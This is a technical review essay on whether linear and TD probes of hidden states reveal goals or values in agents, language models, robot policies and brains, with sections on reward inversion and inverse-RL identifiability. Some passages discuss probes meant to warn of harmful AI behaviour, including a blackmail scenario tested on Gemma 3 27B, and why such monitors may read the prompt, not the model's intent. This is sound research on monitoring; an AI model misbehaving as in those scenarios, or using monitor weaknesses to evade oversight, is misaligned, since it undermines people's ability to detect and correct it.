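The way Xu and colleagues prepare the data makes the probe's readings harder to interpret. Before training the probe, they rescale each number in the hidden state using its mean and spread over the whole answer. The probe's input for an early paragraph therefore depends partly on text the model had not yet written. If a later mistake shifts the mean, the earlier reading can carry some information about that mistake.

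Their best-known example is neuron 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. In one answer that started with a low predicted value but ended correctly, the neuron's activity peaked around the 300th token, where the model reached a key conclusion, and again near the final result. In an answer that started with a high predicted value but failed, it dipped between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The earlier version of the paper found such neurons by searching for high peaks in unexpected successes and deep dips in unexpected failures. Because this search guarantees that the chosen neurons have peaks and dips, only the timing of those peaks and dips counts as evidence.

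Zeroing the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers changed this neuron's pattern completely, while zeroing a random 20 per cent changed it little. Xu and colleagues infer from this that the value and prediction-error neurons form one system. But removing just 1 per cent had almost destroyed the smaller model's ability to solve problems, so zeroing 20 per cent would probably disturb many later signals, whatever they represent.

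The dopamine probe is still useful for detecting when a reasoning step makes an answer better or worse. Choosing steps by its score raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent, even though the probe had learned from a different set of problems. The experimenters supplied the preference for better steps when they used the score to choose between them.

### Errors that Llama computes as it learns

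Xu and colleagues probe models that have finished training, so any TD errors inside them may not correct anything. But a language model can still learn from its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in a model that was learning this way.

In the first task, Llama 3 70B chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so the model had to connect it with the later reward. The prompt told the model to maximise reward and listed its earlier choices and their results. Over 30 rounds, Llama 3 70B did clearly better than chance and often found the best policy, but a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did not.

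Demircan and colleagues fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to estimate the value of each action, fitted best, with a score of 2,729 (lower is better). A learner based only on the immediate reward scored 2,864, and one that repeated frequent actions scored 5,745, worse than chance.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active features, rather than training a probe to predict TD errors. They then checked which features matched the TD errors of the Q-learning model. The best match, in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58. Picking the best of many features inflates this correlation somewhat, but the autoencoders learned the features without any information about TD errors.

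They then set this one feature to zero before each choice, which made Llama perform significantly worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. When they forced the TD feature to a strongly negative value, later layers matched the Q-values and TD errors less well. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model computes something like a TD error and uses it. Llama was also choosing actions for reward here, although reward was its goal only because the prompt had told it to pursue reward.

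In the second task, Llama had to predict the next move of a separate Q-learning agent crossing a five-by-five grid towards a goal, given the agent's earlier moves in the prompt. Llama predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was using the rewards. Again, some of its features correlated with the agent's Q-values and TD errors, and four had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD errors. Removing those four made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while removing weakly correlated features had little effect.

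These features passed a causal test, but they tracked value for the agent on the grid, and Llama received no reward when that agent reached its goal. A researcher who found the same features without knowing the task could easily attribute the agent's goal to Llama.

The third task involved no goal. Demircan and colleagues showed Llama a random walk through a network of 15 named points in three clusters and asked it to predict the next point. After about 100 steps, Llama nearly always predicted a point that could come next. Its hidden states came to reflect the clusters, and some features correlated strongly with the successor representation (the discounted count of future visits to each point) and with the TD errors for learning it.

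## Value-like signals where no goal is needed

A signal that rises and falls with value can appear in a system that isn't pursuing the goal, or even in one unconnected to the task. Neuroscientists looking for value in the brain have been misled by such signals, and researchers using probes could easily make the same mistake.

### Neurons that drift

In a common experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions that pay off with different probabilities, and every so often the experimenter changes the probabilities. According to one theory, the animal keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, called its action value. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen action moves part of the way towards the result:

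Q ← Q + α (R − Q)

Here R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is again the step size. Experimenters calculate these estimates from the animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing follows exactly one of the two. Several studies using this method had classified 10 to 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, as "action-value neurons".

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, 2018) tested the method on neurons that could not represent the values in question. They simulated a learner, calculated its action values and paired them at random with firing from unrelated sources. For comparison, they simulated neurons that followed the learner's action values.

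| Source of the firing | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that follow an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons that drift at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats doing a different learning task | 43% |

Chance alone should have produced just under 10 per cent. The method picked out randomly drifting neurons as often as it did neurons that followed a value.

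The statistical test treats every trial as separate evidence, but action values and the firing of many neurons change slowly. Suppose an animal gets tired and a neuron's firing falls over 200 trials, while one action happens to become less rewarding. The two series then match on nearly every trial, and the test counts this one coincidence 200 times. Collecting more trials doesn't help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false detections did not fall.

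Language models present the same difficulty, because parts of the hidden state and the chance of a correct answer both change gradually as the model writes. For anything that drifts, ten answers of 1,000 tokens each are closer to ten independent observations than to 10,000. If an experimenter trains a probe on some tokens of an answer and tests it on others, the probe can score well just by identifying the answer, because all the tokens in an answer share one outcome. Testing on whole episodes left out of training prevents this, but the probe can still rely on drift that every episode shares, such as a count of steps.

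One of the two remedies Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose is to compare each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other days. A neuron that represents value should match the values from its own session better. This test identified 29 per cent of the simulated action-value neurons, and it classified randomly drifting neurons as action-value neurons at the chance rate. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the standard analysis had classified 32 per cent of neurons as action-value neurons, while the new test classified 3.6 per cent that way. An experimenter could run an equivalent test on a language model by pairing the hidden states of one answer with the rewards of another.

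The other remedy is to change the experiment so that the reward probabilities no longer drift. They vary at random from trial to trial, and a coloured cue shows which set applies. The experimenter then compares firing late in the session with the true probabilities rather than the learner's changing estimates. In simulations, this method identified 59 per cent of the action-value neurons and misclassified only 8.5 per cent of the drifting neurons.

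False detections can also occur without drift, when an animal learns which action to prefer without estimating what either is worth. After each reward, it adjusts how likely it is to choose each action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, along with neurons whose activity followed its probability of choosing the first action. The standard method classified 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, although nothing in the simulation calculated a value. Similarly, a probe's output could track what an agent is about to do and be mistaken for what the agent expects to gain.

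The two can be separated by using the sum of the action values. A neuron that follows the choice depends on the difference between them, and

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

If the experimenter makes both values vary equally, the right-hand side is 0 and such a neuron should not follow the sum. When neurons were required to follow both the sum and the difference, 32 per cent of the simulated action-value neurons qualified, as did 5 per cent of the choice neurons and 0.2 per cent of the drifting ones.

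In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) gave a good reply to doubts about their method. They reanalysed their recordings from 27 rats with stricter tests. Some tests replaced each neuron's activity with artificial activity that drifted just as much but at random times. Action-value signals survived those tests in every brain area tested except one part of the striatum. Comparison with other sessions left fewer neurons with these signals, but still more than expected by chance in several areas.

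They also argue that comparison with other sessions can be too strict. Their sessions all used the same four pairs of reward probabilities, and the better side switched at every change, so values were similar from one day to the next. A real action-value neuron could therefore match the values from another session as well as its own. As for choice, many neurons carried a mixture of action values, their sum and their difference, and few represented only one of these. Drift had inflated the earlier percentages but did not fully account for them.

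### What the camera already shows

Zhang and colleagues probed robot policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations, which did not require them to estimate success. Each policy turns a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a wine bottle on a rack, into movements of a robot arm. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts in a simulator. They trained linear probes to predict a value for about 312,000 moments in these attempts: 0.99 raised to the number of steps left if the attempt would succeed, and 0 if it would fail.

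They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Input to the probe | R² on new attempts at known tasks | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (robot policy) | 0.756 | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.690 | 0.510 |
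| CLIP (image encoder) | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Position of the robot's own joints and gripper | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Fraction of the attempt elapsed | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Identity of the task | −0.001 | −0.002 |

DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose image encoders trained on ordinary pictures, not on robot control. They still reach about 90 per cent of the best policy's score. A random projection, which mixes its inputs with random weights, reaches 74 per cent. Most of what the probes predict is therefore already in the picture. If the gripper has closed round the bottle and is hovering over the rack, the attempt will probably succeed, and a system can register this without having the goal of putting the bottle on the rack.

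Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores across different models as evidence that the signal isn't a quirk of one network. That is reasonable if the question is what information the networks contain, but the similarity counts against the probe as a way to detect goals, because two of the networks have no goal in the scene at all. Pi0.5's best score in known tasks, 0.738, even comes from its vision encoder, whose output doesn't change with the instruction, so the probe had no access to what the robot had been told to do.

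The low scores for elapsed time and task identity don't fully rule them out as shortcuts, since a probe could combine the two, for instance by learning that attempts at one task usually fail if they last beyond 150 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore took pairs of moments from the same task and timestep whose targets differed by at least 0.2, and measured how often the probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher target. A probe that used only the task and the time would score both moments equally, which counts as 50 per cent. Averaged over ten runs, the Pi0.5 probes ordered 92 per cent of the pairs correctly, and shuffling the labels reduced this to 50 per cent.

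This is strong evidence that elapsed time and task labels, alone or together, don't explain the result. But the two moments in a pair still show different scenes. Eighty steps into an attempt to push a plate, one robot may be touching the plate while another has missed it. An image encoder could distinguish these scenes, and a probe trained on its output could rank them. Zhang and colleagues report this test only for Pi0.5, so we don't know how many pairs DINOv2 or CLIP would order correctly. A similar figure for them would suggest that the test measures how well a network represents the scene.

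A test of the goal should hold the scene fixed and change the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of this. When a robot is carrying a bottle towards the rack, for example, the instruction to put it there should give a higher value than an instruction about a drawer. One Pi0.5 probe scored the original instruction higher in 54 per cent of 14,080 comparisons, and two others did so in 45 and 37 per cent. The first probe's results varied widely by task, from 91 per cent for the wine rack to 9 per cent for opening the top drawer. The instruction clearly affects the score, but not reliably in the way it should if the score measured progress towards the goal. However, the probes had never been trained on mismatched images and instructions, so some of the failure may be due to the probes rather than the policy.

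The probes' accuracy also depended heavily on whether the task was familiar. On another benchmark, RobotWin, probes on Pi0.5's vision encoder had an R² of 0.87 for new attempts at known tasks but −0.85 for new tasks, which is much worse than always guessing the average.

Their last experiment used the score to choose actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 sequences of actions. The simulator carried out the first five actions of each, the probe scored the resulting scene, and a selector picked one sequence for the robot to follow.

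| Task | Usual decoding | Random choice among candidates | Choice using the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The gains on the first two tasks are real, but they can't all be attributed to the probe. If any candidate completed the task in the simulator, the selector chose from the successful ones. Otherwise it added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Comparing this selector with one that used only the simulator would show how much the probe contributed. The researchers also trained a less computationally demanding scorer to imitate the selector. Compared with random choice, it raised success from 70 to 86 per cent on the top drawer but lowered it from 50 to 46 per cent on the middle drawer.

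As in Xu and colleagues' test on reasoning steps, the experimenters supplied the preference for high scores. Pi0.5 normally has no such selector.

### The side the ball is on

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tested whether a probe can find value without any information about rewards. Their agents played Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The main agent had two separate networks, a critic that estimates value and a policy network that chooses actions.

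The researchers trained the probe using a property of value in Pong. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. They presented each moment to the network from both players' viewpoints and trained the probe to give opposite outputs. An extra term in the training objective kept the probe from outputting 0 both times.

This method had some success in finding value in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features reverse when the players change places, so they have the property that was supposed to identify value. They are also much more prominent in the network's activity than value is.

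Dumas and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's outputs and found that they could read value from the policy network as well. This is weak evidence that the policy network evaluates positions, because the critic mostly predicted an even game until the ball had passed the agent, and a probe could match that fairly well by reading the ball's position. They present the work as an early exploration. They didn't compare the probes' predictions with actual returns, and they didn't properly test a way of removing the two ball features.

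One proposal in the discussion below the post was to train a probe by minimising squared TD errors calculated from the true rewards. A commenter objected that this felt like "cheating", because it is hard to separate what actually happens from what the agent thought would happen. The objection applies to every TD probe whose cumulant comes from the environment. If the ball's position predicts the next point, the probe will learn to use it, whether or not the agent has formed its own expectation.

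### The prompt and the next action

For a language model, the prompt can play the same role as the ball. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether probes can warn of harmful behaviour before it happens. In one test, they wrote the opening of an unsafe answer for Llama 3.1 8B and probed the model's hidden state at the end of it. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common behaviour.

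A probe can produce figures like these by detecting only the subject of the prompt. In an invented example, half the prompts are about chemistry and half are about finance. The model continues unsafely in 55 per cent of the chemistry cases and 5 per cent of the finance cases. Always guessing "safe" is right 70 per cent of the time. A probe that predicts "unsafe" for chemistry and "safe" for finance is right 75 per cent of the time and has an AUC of 0.80, although it can't distinguish one chemistry prompt from another.

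The example doesn't prove that this happened in Llama, but another result also suggests it did. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, the probe brought no gain in five of six combinations. A probe that had found the model's decision to misbehave should have transferred better.

They also compared the hidden states of Google's Gemma 3 27B on two versions of a blackmail scenario that had the same text up to a certain point. The hidden states were indistinguishable before the texts diverged, as expected, because the model processes text in order and the same text produces the same activity. Any difference a probe detects between the two scenarios must therefore start with a difference in the text the model has read.

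A probe trained on other people's labels can also predict a model's behaviour. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on whether the messages in a data set were harmful and others on whether the model's own answers were harmful. They then tested how well both predicted harm in the model's future answers. Averaged over seven models, the AUC was 0.94 for the probes trained on the data set's labels and 0.96 for those trained on the model's behaviour, so recognising harmful content was enough for nearly all of the predictive success.

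*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for signals about future behaviour. The researchers stopped models after each sentence of reasoning, sampled ten continuations and recorded how often a behaviour such as refusal followed. Probes on the hidden states at those points predicted the more likely outcome with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were less accurate.

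This design can separate cases that share a prompt. In one example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a 70 per cent chance of complying with a request after one opening sentence and a 40 per cent chance after another. The main difference was that one sentence began with "Okay" and the other with "Alright". The subject area was the same both times, so it couldn't account for the gap. But the reported accuracies combine many prompts, and they are compared only with random guessing and the average outcome. Neither comparison shows how well a reader of the prompt and the reasoning could have predicted the result. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the probes capture the model's intentions, but the results would also fit a forecast based on the text so far.

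### Failure three steps ahead

The strongest predictions come from work on agents performing multi-step tasks. *Goal-Drift Probes* tests whether a probe can detect an agent losing track of its objective before it takes the action that fails. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Linear probes predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUC of 0.989, far above probes on randomly projected activity, behavioural baselines and tests with shuffled labels.

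The probes might have relied on the step count to predict the outcome. An ALFWorld episode runs until the agent succeeds or reaches the step limit, so failed episodes tend to be long. If most successes finish within 15 steps, a hidden state that records "step 27" is strong evidence of failure. To test for this shortcut, the researchers removed from every number in the hidden state the part that a linear function of the step count could predict, and trained the probes on what was left. The AUC stayed at or above 0.939 in every layer.

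This control rules out a probe that relies on a linear trace of the step count. It may not rule out a curved trace, such as a number that stays at 0 until step 20 and then jumps to 1. Comparing successful and failed episodes at the same step, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robots, would rule that out too. Still, the drop from 0.989 to 0.939 suggests that the step count contributed only a little to the probes' performance. The probes also worked on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on (0.99), on two new collections of episodes (0.88 to 0.91) and in a Llama model (0.97 to 0.98).

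The probes predict failure well, but it is harder to say whether the failure comes from a drifting goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and they measure it by the agent's behaviour under competing goals. The *Technical Report* (2025) on these experiments scores an investing agent on how far its new investments depart from the assigned goal, and on whether it fails to sell stocks that serve another goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift slightly differently, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, such as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has.

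An agent can fail without its goal changing. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama 2 agent in ALFWorld that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searched the shelves sensibly, then hallucinated that the roll was in a drawer that didn't exist, and failed. The agent was wrong about the room, but it was still looking for the paper, so its goal may not have changed. Kaur and colleagues found that linear probes could separate steps that tended to lead to success from those that tended to lead to failure, and the step where the agent hallucinated would count among the latter.

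Probes can also predict failure before an agent's goal has had much chance to drift. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail, reading the hidden state at the end of each action. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, the probes had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first action for two of the three agents. In ALFWorld, an early signal reached 0.815 with a Qwen model the same size as the one in *Goal-Drift Probes*. Predictions this early probably reflect how hard the task is for the agent, or whether the agent has misunderstood it.

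Some of the signal does develop later. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUC for one of Ruan and colleagues' agents rose from 0.591 after the first action to 0.896 by the third. A change of goal could have made failure easier to predict, but so could a bad search result or a wrong click.

*Goal-Drift Probes* also reports that different kinds of failure have similar directions in the hidden state, with cosines of at least 0.79 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). The paper interprets this as a single "about-to-fail" axis. "About-to-fail" describes the result better than "goal drift" does, because an agent can expect to fail while keeping the same goal. One test would be to remove an object that the task requires. An agent that kept searching for it would be certain to fail without having drifted, so the probe's response would show whether it tracks failure or drift. A second test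 could use an agent that abandoned its task and succeeded at another, since it would have drifted without failing at what it was doing.

A failure monitor is useful whether or not its signal reflects a goal. Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop episodes that looked hopeless. In the best case, this cut the generated text by 60 per cent, with a target of keeping 90 per cent of the successful episodes.

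### Random labels, untrained networks and raw inputs

Sometimes the signal comes from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat", for example, might always be labelled a verb. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

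| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises far more. Xu and colleagues' value probe has about as many hidden units as the large probe, so its selectivity would be worth measuring.

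A linear probe can also have no selectivity. In the corridor, the hidden state has one number for each of the five cells, so the probe can fit any five cell values exactly. If the experimenter gave each cell a random reward and kept those rewards fixed, a TD probe would learn their discounted sums as accurately as it learned the door predictions.

Random labels can make a control task a poor imitation of the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A control task should keep whatever structure the experimenter suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for steps in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls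 gives every state at the same position the same random label, which tests how well the probe can read position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, so position alone could not explain their success.

A selective probe may still detect something that training did not produce. To test for this, an experimenter trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran this test on a network trained to build candidate drug molecules. Probes predicting how drug-like a molecule was scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. The first score alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had learned some chemistry.

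Comparing a trained network with one untrained copy isn't enough, because random weights vary. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, two random copies of the same network differed by 0.03 on average and by as much as 0.115. A trained network that beats a single copy by 0.02 may do so only because that copy's random weights happened to perform poorly.

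Similar probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks doesn't prove that training added nothing, either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe labelled 96.3 per cent of words correctly from an untrained network and 96.6 per cent from the second layer of a trained one, but its selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. With the trained layer, the probe seems to have relied less on memorised words and more on learned grammar.

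The raw-input baseline trains a probe on the agent's observations instead of its hidden state. If this probe does just as well, there is no evidence that the agent's network has computed anything useful for the prediction. If the hidden state gives better predictions, the network has made the information easier for a probe to extract. The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. A linear probe on raw pixels is a weak baseline, since almost any network that recognises objects will beat it. DINOv2 and CLIP were much stronger baselines for the robot policies, because they process the same images well but play no part in choosing the actions.

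For a language agent, the equivalent would be a separate model given the instructions and everything the agent has seen and done. Ruan and colleagues instead compared their probes with a simpler baseline, which used the probabilities of the agent's words, the length of its text and the number of earlier error messages. The probes clearly outperformed it. But the baseline had no access to the meaning of the task, so it couldn't have accounted for one recipe being harder than another. The comparison shows that the hidden states contain more information than those statistics, but not whether they contain more than the transcript.

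A network that only forecasts the weather, and has no goal, could still pass all of these tests.

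## Why a value function does not fix the goal behind it

An experimenter could train a TD probe on a weather-forecasting network with rainfall as the cumulant, and the probe would estimate a general value function for rain. Working backwards from a TD probe's values to the reward that would produce them only recovers the cumulant that the experimenter chose, so it does not reveal a goal in the network.

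### Recovering the cumulant

According to the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

r(s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the corridor, the door probe outputs 1 in cell 2 and 0 in the doorway, so the inferred reward for that step is 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1. For every other step it is 0. The agent therefore appears to be rewarded for reaching the door. The same calculation with an exit probe gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, although the agent and its hidden states haven't changed.

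The reason lies in the TD error. Its average over the possible next steps is

E[δ] = c + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) = c − r(s)

where c is the expected cumulant. Training brings this average close to 0, so the inferred reward r approaches c. For the weather network, the calculation would return rainfall.

Inverting a value signal to recover its cumulant can reveal something about the agent only if the signal did not come from a probe trained on that cumulant. The signal could instead come from the agent's critic, or from a feature that researchers identify by some other property. Dumas and colleagues tried the second approach in Pong, using a signal that reverses when the players swap places.

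Even then, the experimenter has to know the agent's discount factor. If the exit values come from γ = 0.9 and the experimenter assumes 0.8, the inferred rewards are 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1 for the first three steps and 1 for the last. The agent would wrongly seem to get a small reward for entering the doorway. The signal's scale and offset matter too. A feature equal to aV + b gives an inferred reward of ar + (1 − γ)b. If a is negative, a goal looks like something to avoid, and if b is positive, the agent seems to get a small reward for every step it stays in the corridor.

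### An exit-seeker with the door's values

Suppose an experimenter solved these problems and could read the agent's own value function without error. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of changes to the reward that leave optimal behaviour the same but alter the value function. Designers use these changes, called potential-based shaping, to give a learner hints about its progress. They choose a potential Φ, which is any function of the state that equals 0 once the episode is over, and replace the reward R with

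R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode that starts in s₀, the discounted extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The later potentials cancel, as the later predictions do in a sum of TD errors. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the best actions stay the same. The new value function is V′ = V − Φ.

Φ can be almost any function, so V′ can be too. In the corridor, let the original reward be 1 for reaching the exit, and let Φ be the exit value minus the door prediction in each cell, which is −0.081, −0.09, −0.1, 1 and 0 in cells 0 to 4.

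| Step | Original reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to the doorway | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Doorway to the exit | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Staying in the doorway | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Doorway back to cell 2 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.09 |

An agent that is optimal for the new reward has values of 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0 in cells 0 to 3, which exactly match the door predictions, but it behaves like an agent whose goal is to leave. If someone blocked the exit, an agent whose goal was to reach the door would still walk to it. This agent would gain 1 by entering the doorway and then lose 0.1 on every step it stayed there. Starting from cell 2, it would get a total of 0.1, the same as if it never moved, so it has no reason to go to the door.

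Inverting this agent's value function along its usual walk would correctly recover a reward at the door. It would miss the costs of staying and backing out, because those apply to steps the agent never takes.

Shaping changes the Q-value of an action, meaning the value of taking it and then following the policy, by −Φ(s) for every action available in state s, so the differences between their Q-values stay the same. A probe for these differences would come closer to what determines the agent's choices than a probe for V.

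Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that shaping terms are the only additions to a reward that preserve optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this holds even if optimal behaviour must be preserved under only a much smaller set of dynamics. In a single environment, many other changes to the reward also preserve optimal behaviour.

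### What behaviour leaves open

Working out a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If R lists the reward for each state, the policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π and P_a give the probability of each next state under the policy and under action a. Multiplying the rewards by the middle factor, the successor representation, gives the values. The inequality therefore requires the next state to be at least as valuable, on average, after the agent's own action as after any other action.

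A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies this condition, because all behavior then earns the same reward. In the corridor, walking right is optimal both for an agent rewarded at the exit and for one that loses 1 on every step until it gets out.

Could a value function narrow these possibilities down? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The size of the bonus is set by a number λ, and such agents take every action with some probability. For any observed policy π and any function v of the state, they prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

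f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The values of the n states provide the remaining n.

Behaviour gives the policy that the formula needs, and a probe might give v. But the formula works for any v, so it can't show that the probe's v is the agent's own value function. Suppose an agent wanders at random, and an experimenter assigns a value of 10 to one cell and 0 to the others. With γ = 0.9, the formula produces a reward of −9 for stepping into that cell and +10 for acting there, apart from a constant. These cancel out after discounting, so random wandering is still optimal. An experimenter who used a door probe for v would likewise get a reward that explained the agent's behaviour perfectly, whether or not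 the agent valued the door.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much various kinds of data reveal about the reward. It assumes unlimited data and a known, fixed environment.

| What the observer knows | What could still differ in the reward |
|---|---|
| Q-values for every state and action | How an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
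| Action probabilities of an agent that favours better actions | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
| All optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another | Only rewards for impossible steps |

People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the noisy judge's error rate shows how far apart the options are.

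Q-values reveal more than behaviour does, and much more than V. They cover actions the agent doesn't take, so they would show how much return it would lose by backing out of the doorway. Some of this extra information is irrelevant to the agent's goal, though. A shaped reward gives different Q-values from the original, but an agent that is optimal for either one acts the same way.

Different reward functions can fit the same Q-values, and the differences between them can matter as soon as the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and its expected reward is 1. The rewards for the two rooms could be 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. If the probability of room A rises to 60 per cent, the expected reward stays at 1 in the first case but becomes 21 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, reward functions that fit the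 old Q-values exactly can give any expected reward under the new dynamics. Their result requires that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, exact Q-values determine it, provided the observer also knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

### Telling means from ends

A value function also assigns value to things that only lead to a reward. Suppose an agent can pick up a key on its first step and open a safe with it on its second. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the safe and nothing for the key, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the starting state has a value of 0.9. It would have the same value if the agent got 0.9 for picking up the key and nothing for opening the safe. So we can't tell from the starting state's value whether the agent wants the key for its own sake or only to open the safe.

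Changing the dynamics can show whether an agent wants the key or the contents of the safe. If someone leaves the safe unlocked and within one step of the start, an agent that wants the contents will go straight to the safe, while an agent that wants the key will still pick up the key.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a similar example with a maze. An agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that stays wherever it arrives would choose y at 4 steps over x at 11 only if the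 reward at y were at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of the reward at x.

If experimenters can set the dynamics freely, they can recover the whole reward function up to its scale and an additive constant. In Amin and Singh's procedure, they first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to identify the best and worst. They then offer a choice between staying in some other state and gambling between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the best state, the other state's reward lies 30 per cent of the way from worst to best. Since one environment can test many states at once, about 20 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 1 per cent of the full range.

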